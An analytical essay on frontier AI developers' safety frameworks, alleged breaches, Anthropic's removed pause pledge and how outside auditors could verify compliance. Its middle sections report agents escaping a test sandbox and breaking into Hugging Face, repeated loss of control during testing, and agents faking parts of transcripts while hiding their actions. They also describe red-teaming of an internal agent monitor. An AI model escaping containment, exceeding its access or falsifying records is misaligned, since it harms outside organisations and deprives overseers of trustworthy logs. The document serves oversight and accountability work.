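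OpenAI's reading has some logic, since the table describes this danger only for autonomous models. But a company that wants to limit a requirement would normally put the limit next to the requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, had already treated cyber capability as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A second table in the framework gives the critics little support. In it, OpenAI promised a report on misalignment safeguards if a model was High in any tracked category, but the promise appears in the row on long-range autonomy. If it applied to every High model, it would also have covered earlier models that OpenAI was already treating as High in biology.

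Even on OpenAI's reading, compliance depends on how autonomous the model was. OpenAI assessed this using indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI was also more cautious about cybersecurity, where it treated the model as High without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, than about autonomy, where it relied on the model not having demonstrated the ability.

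A reader could find this conflict by comparing the framework with the safety report, but would need OpenAI's test results, and would need to know how widely its staff were using the model, to resolve it. The reader would also have to check that the Preparedness Framework was the document OpenAI had published to satisfy SB 53. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public finding appears to have followed. The breach is still only alleged, though the critics have a reasonable case.

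Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. The law lets a company change its own framework, so OpenAI could have published a revised table the week before the release, and the same conduct would then have complied with the framework.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is the most important amendment so far. The original policy assigned models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. PC Gamer quotes its statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its safety procedures. The rewrite, Version 3.0, has no general pledge of this kind.

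Besides making the argument about careless competitors described earlier, Anthropic said in its explanation that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the researchers finished.

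Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act together. It now saw little progress from the federal government, and uncertain test results made a poor argument for intervention. A single company might also be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

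Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, give another reason in the company's favour. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare it, which might have misled outsiders about the risk.

They also explain that the pledge was never absolute. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, in October 2024, a footnote permitted weaker safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anyone who read the footnotes could have known that the pledge depended on competitors, but many people believed it was binding, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct that impression. In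 2026, Semafor still described the old policy as a "binary trigger".

Critics have a substantial case. A pause would have required a sacrifice from Anthropic, which would have made it a believable sign that the company thought the danger was serious. Breaking the pledge would also have attracted more public scrutiny than a report in which the company admits high risk and justifies release anyway. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own pledges without publishing reports like its new ones. The critics also ask why a company that blames a lack of collective action doesn't campaign harder for regulation. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments, and it grades its own progress.

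Anthropic also removed its threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, a less prominent change that may matter as much as the pause. If a model reached that threshold, the old policy required the company to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic kept only the higher threshold, for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Its Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis, but it no longer promises to write an affirmative case.

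Williams and Freund at first viewed Anthropic's rewrite negatively, but came to see it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. The existing safeguards stayed in place, and the new Risk Reports also cover some models that only staff can use. I would give their point about honesty more weight if Anthropic had made the change while its models were far from every threshold.

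The developer said some models had already "clearly approached" the old thresholds. It was unsure whether they had passed them, so it had added the relevant safeguards as a precaution.

Anyone who compared the two versions could see all of this, but a check against the current text alone would miss it. A company could pass every such check by rewriting each rule just before it would have applied. The reviewer therefore has to work out what the old rule would have required when it was removed. Reviewers can do this for Anthropic, which keeps its old versions online and gave its reasons. It is harder when a company changes its wording without a clear explanation, as xAI did.

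### Agents that left the test environment

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had also breached three real organisations, during misconfigured evaluations.

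OpenAI's framework covered this stage only in part. In the disputed table row, OpenAI named the danger that a model might get around a sandbox. But it tied the matching safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, and a test does not obviously count as one. It required safeguards throughout development only for models at the higher, Critical level.

Another problem is that, under the framework, OpenAI measures a model's abilities before applying the safeguards for that level. Testers have to let a model try to break into computers to find out whether it can, so the most dangerous moment may come before anyone knows which safeguards the model needs.

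Anthropic's policy had a wider gap, because its risk domains do not include cyber attacks. Williams and Freund note that earlier versions listed cyber operations only as an ability under "active assessment", and that version 3.0 removed even this reference without explanation.

A reader could have noticed these gaps in advance but could not have learned about the incidents from the frameworks. OpenAI itself seems to have found out late. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that the company learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

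California is suing OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No court has tested these claims yet. If they are true, part of this case is a breach rather than a gap in the rules, but OpenAI breached public assurances and internal rules that a reviewer of the framework might never examine.

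OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to.

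In August, after the attack, OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems and began preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. One expert cited by Fortune (2026) thinks tougher rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

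Another incident from the same summer shows that a gap in the rules need not lead to harm. By OpenAI's own account, it gave some staff limited, monitored access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. Monitoring apparently caught the problem, so OpenAI could pause access, write new tests based on what it had seen, strengthen the safeguards and then restore access.

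### When a framework seems to have held

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the most striking case of a developer apparently following an inconvenient rule. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level, and Axios reported that the company would limit access to the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The version for ordinary customers, released from 3 September, refuses advanced cyber requests.

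These steps delayed OpenAI and probably reduced its sales, which makes them better evidence than a statement of principle. But the April 2025 framework went beyond restricting access and required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Pausing the work that failed the new controls is narrower than halting all development. OpenAI may have specified the missing standard in time, in which case it could properly continue. We can't tell from the 2025 text whether OpenAI complied, because the text left the standard for OpenAI to write later.

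It is also hard to know how much of this restraint came from the framework. OpenAI had discovered only weeks earlier that its agents had attacked another company, and it faced intense public attention. A developer without a framework might also have restricted a dangerous model in those circumstances.

Anthropic's use of its ASL-3 safeguards is less open to that doubt. The old policy required stronger protection once a model might help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate filters to comply with this rule, and it applied the safeguards to the relevant models in May 2025. It did so without pressure from a comparable scandal and before SB 53 became law. Outsiders can partly check the claim by testing whether the model blocks dangerous questions, but only the company can show that it built the filters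 because of the policy.

Anthropic also says that it could apply these safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. It rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to become much harder, so the ASL-3 case shows that the policy worked when compliance was easier. Nobody can now observe whether the old pledge would have stopped Anthropic from releasing a model that its competitors were about to match.

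## What would an audit have to examine besides the documents?

Outsiders couldn't settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI held the test results and the records of how widely its staff were using the model. An auditor with access to such evidence would take one sentence from the policy and trace it to the records, people and systems behind it. The two examples below show how this would work for an invented lender and an invented developer.

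### A lender's quarterly test

The lender's standard reads, "Every quarter, the head of credit risk compares approval rates for men and women on every live credit model, and investigates any ratio below 0.8 within 30 days."

| Step | What the auditor does | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sentence | Checks that it names a task, a person, a limit and a deadline | Coverage; design adequacy |
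| Request records | Asks for a year of comparisons, the list of live models and the file on each investigation | Operating effectiveness |
| Draw a sample | Picks 60 applications at random from the loan system and looks for each one in the comparisons | Operating effectiveness |
| Hold interviews | Questions the analyst who runs the comparison, then the head of credit risk separately | Design adequacy; operating effectiveness |
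| Repeat the test | Recalculates one quarter from the loan system's raw data | Operating effectiveness; outcome testing |

If the lender has six models, there should be 24 comparisons for the year, and the auditor should read them all. If three were missing and she asked for only four, chosen at random, she would have a 56% chance of not noticing. She should get the list of models from someone other than the team that runs the tests, because a model missing from that team's list will also be missing from its tests.

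The lender has too many applications to check individually. If the auditor samples 60 and all of them appear correctly in the comparisons, she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. With 25 applications and no errors, the limit would be about 11%. These limits hold because her sample, unlike ASIC's, is random.

In the interviews, she asks the analyst which applications he leaves out and asks both people what happened the last time a ratio fell below 0.8. Their accounts should match each other and the investigation file.

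Rerunning the analyst's spreadsheet will probably reproduce his answer, because it contains his data. Suppose it shows that the lender approved 500 of 1,000 men and 344 of 800 women, or 50% and 43%, for a ratio of 0.86. The analyst counted only finished applications, but the loan system has records of another 40 men and 120 women whom the model turned down before they had finished the form. Including them lowers the rates to 48.1% and 37.4% and the ratio to 0.78, which the lender should have investigated. The auditor has also found a design fault, because the standard doesn't define "applicant".

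She can extend outcome testing by comparing how often approved men and approved women default. If the women default noticeably less often, the model may be applying a stricter standard to them. This is only a clue, because one group may have more applicants far above the cut-off.

### A developer's release approval

The developer's framework reads: "Before we release a new frontier model, we test it for dangerous cyber capabilities, and the Chief Safety Officer approves the release in writing."

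| Step | What the auditor does | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sentence | Looks for definitions of "release" and "new" | Coverage; design adequacy |
| Request records | Asks for test reports, written approvals and logs showing which version went live and when | Operating effectiveness |
| Draw a sample | Takes every release in the year, plus a random selection of updates that the company did not treat as new models | Design adequacy; operating effectiveness |
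| Hold interviews | Questions the officer, the testers and the engineers who put models into service | Design adequacy; operating effectiveness |
| Repeat the test | Reruns part of the evaluation on the version customers are using, then attacks the safeguards | Design adequacy; operating effectiveness; a substitute for outcome testing |

Dates alone can mislead an auditor. For example, testers might finish on 3 March, an officer might approve the release on 5 March, and the company might release the model on 12 March. Those dates are in the right order, but if the logs show that engineers kept training the model until 9 March, nobody tested the released version. To catch this, the auditor needs every record to identify the exact version, because the model's name stays the same.

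The auditor asks the officer what she read before approving each release, how long she had, and whether she has ever refused one. An officer who approved nine releases within minutes of receiving the test reports would have complied with the written requirement, but her approval would be a poor safeguard.

Repeating the evaluation can also help an auditor distinguish whether the company ran the tests it promised from whether those tests were adequate. Suppose the company reported that the model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks, against a limit of 20. If the model solves 13 when the auditor repeats the test, the difference could easily be due to chance. If she gives the model better tools and it solves 24, the company still kept its promise to test, but its tests were too weak to show what the model could do.

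The developer's auditor has no catastrophes to count, so the closest substitute for testing outcomes is to attack the safeguards. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor agents inside the company. They found several new weaknesses.

### Third-party compliance reviews

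*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes third-party compliance reviews, in which an outside body checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. Such a review would cover most of the developer's trail. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning these reviews when the paper came out.

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer. The four largest accounting firms know how to check compliance and handle secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Organisations that test models, such as METR, have the opposite strengths and had never conducted a compliance review. The paper therefore favours using both if the company can afford it. Consultancies, law firms, security auditors and specialist AI auditors each cover only part of the work.

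The paper also sorts the evidence into four types. Applied to the release promise, they would show different things:

| Evidence | Examples | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | The officer exists and has authority over releases |
| Procedural | Approval emails, internal test reports | She approved each release, and when |
| Operational | Staff interviews, following one release from start to finish | She considered the results and could have refused |
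| Technical | System logs, test results, the reviewer's own tests | The company tested the version it released |

In the most limited version, an accounting firm looks only at structural evidence, and the company announces that a review took place. This is barely more than a document-based audit, and it would miss a release that the officer never approved. In the most thorough version, the reviewers use all four types of evidence every year. The company publishes a summary, gives fuller results to governments and major customers, and delays some work until it complies in the most important areas. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could already manage the most limited version or one between the two.

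Before checking anything, the reviewer has to decide what counts as compliance. The paper recommends turning each commitment into yes-or-no controls and testing a random selection of them. For a promise to keep a safety case accurate after release, the controls might include naming two people to monitor it and meeting after every release. But the company, or a firm it hires, would write the controls, so a company that wrote an undemanding framework could also make the controls easy to pass.

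Homewood and colleagues leave the question of whether the framework is adequate to a different kind of review, so a developer that promised very little and kept its promises could pass every compliance review.

### How much assurance?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors judge both whether a company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry best practice. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how far they can rely on the result.

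| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through a standard connection, some internal documents, a few key staff | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Decision records, samples of logs, safety cases, staff from several departments | Problems outside her samples; sophisticated fraud |
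| 3. High | Several years | All models and processes, with continuous monitoring | Elaborate deception by several parties |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Computing hardware as well, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

At level 1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for how it approved a release. At level 2, she repeats some of its tests and checks the approval records. In the paper's example of a level 2 conclusion, which concerns the second trail above, the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

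Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. They estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2%. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more auditing, but cost still looks like a weak reason for a large developer to refuse.

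Level 2 still relies on the company not actively deceiving the auditor, so a developer that kept a second, undisclosed model for its own staff could pass.

### Auditors on the payroll

An internal audit team could repeat the same checks every month and see material that a company would never show an outsider. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes a team that checks whether risk management works and reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines. He acknowledges that such a team adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on its members' ability to spot bad practice.

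*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses what an internal audit team should cover beyond individual models, how much technical information it should see, whether to hire staff or bring in outsiders, and how often the team should report. The team's work could help a company prepare for an outside review and make that review cheaper. But the public has little reason to trust a clean report from a company's own employees, so internal and external audits serve different readers.

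### What METR has been able to see

METR has examined non-public evidence at several developers. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It also noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR's confidence rested partly on evidence from outside the report. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

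Two months later, METR (2026) was harsher about Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

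An error like the miscounted answer is hard to find without the survey responses. But in these reviews, METR judged whether the evidence supported a claim about risk, not whether Anthropic had complied with every step in its policy.

METR's freedom to publish has varied. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top.

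METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI after the July attack on Hugging Face. They questioned nine researchers and worked with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR said that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

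OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196, using a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. METR then drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. It estimated that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The lender's auditor uses the same check when she looks for 60 applications in the comparisons.

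OpenAI did not let METR run the main model involved in the attack, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, which might be the most important subjects for a regulator. METR had separately said a thorough investigation needs the ability to run every model involved and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

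The records were also less reliable than a bank's. While experimenting with ways to hide their actions, the agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. There was so much text that METR had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Auditors relying on a developer's logs will need some assurance that its agents can't edit them.

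### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei pledged to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced its first full arrangement on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them. Anthropic's other evaluators start on more limited terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, needs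 approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. One of the claims they will test is that no model has tried to subvert the company's control during internal use. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators get only what each assessment needs. One term would directly affect the interview step in an audit trail, since Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a tester tells Apollo that an officer approved a model before the results were in. Without a record to prove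 it, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish the claim. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could only report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. An auditor shouldn't rely on one person's word anyway, but here the company under review decides whether to confirm it.

Employees also have to be willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October, and that two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Homewood and colleagues had warned that staff may censor themselves in reviews, and recommended anonymous surveys and protection for whistleblowers.

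### Who can compel an audit?

Anthropic and OpenAI invited these evaluators in and could decline to renew the arrangements. The White House Accord of 29 September, which both companies signed along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, encourages companies to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", but nobody can enforce it.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Starting in 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent auditor annually. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no such requirement.

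MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI*, written before the bill became law, explains that the auditor must judge whether the company complies with its own framework, whether its internal controls work (their operating effectiveness), and whether there are "material gaps". "Material gaps" could mean places where the company failed to follow its framework, or dangers that the framework doesn't cover. If it means only the first, an Illinois auditor could give a clean report to a company with an empty framework.

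Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the auditors instead. As introduced, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report their misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have allowed the state to approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits. Neither bill would have forced a developer to accept an audit. The state can still use subpoenas when it suspects wrongdoing, as it did after the July attack, but the harm may already have happened by then.

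The European Union's AI Office can act earlier. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, request access to source code, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office has no duty to inspect every developer each year, so its effect depends largely on how often it uses these powers.

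| | Can the company refuse? | What the reviewer judges |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No, if it is large enough | Compliance with the company's own framework, working controls and material gaps |
| EU AI Office | Not without risking a fine | Compliance with the AI Act, including whether the company has done enough about systemic risks |
| METR's reviews of risk reports | Yes | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion |
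| Apollo at OpenAI | Yes | Four claims about subversion |
| White House Accord | Yes | Whatever the company and its auditor agree |

Companies can't refuse two of the reviews, and only the European one clearly lets the reviewer say that a company kept its promises but still did too little.

### Can outsiders do this well?

An auditor may favor a company that chooses and pays it. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic funds the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in the July investigation. METR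 also knew that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in again. It says this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the PCAOB can inspect and punish those auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with limits on people moving between jobs at auditors and developers. At their level 3, someone other than the company would have to fund the audit. Illinois already charges large developers to help pay for its new regime, so a state could collect audit fees the same way and choose the auditor itself.

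Developers worry more about secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly because they feared evaluators would carry information to rivals. (Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve whole reports.) The risk is real, and Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But secrets can be protected without giving the company control of the conclusions. An auditor can read documents in a supervised room and leave without copies. METR also keeps its team at Anthropic separate, so that even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material, according to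 Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

There may also be too few qualified people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. He is probably right about auditing a whole company, but any competent auditor can check much of the release trail by matching version identifiers and comparing the dates of tests, approvals and releases. That would free the few experts to rerun evaluations and attack safeguards.

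The lack of an agreed standard is harder to overcome. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) offers recommendations, but a company that expects to be audited has an interest in what the rules say. An auditor could instead hold each developer to its own framework, but a company with 50 precise promises will then fail more often than one with five vague ones, and readers could easily mistake the second company for the safer one. The auditor can reduce this danger by listing the commitments that were too vague to test and publishing a separate judgement of whether the framework is adequate.

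Models also change too quickly for annual audits to keep up. METR's review of the research section in Anthropic's February report came out on 8 May, and an annual audit of Illinois developers will often cover models they have already replaced. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each conclusion should state the conditions under which it holds and expire when they change. Automated monitoring would track changes in the models, and a major release or incident would trigger a new review. Auditors would still periodically examine things that change more slowly, such as who can stop a release. If an auditor finds that the officer approved eight of last year's nine releases after seeing the right tests, that is some evidence of how the company will handle the tenth, even if none of the nine models is still in use.
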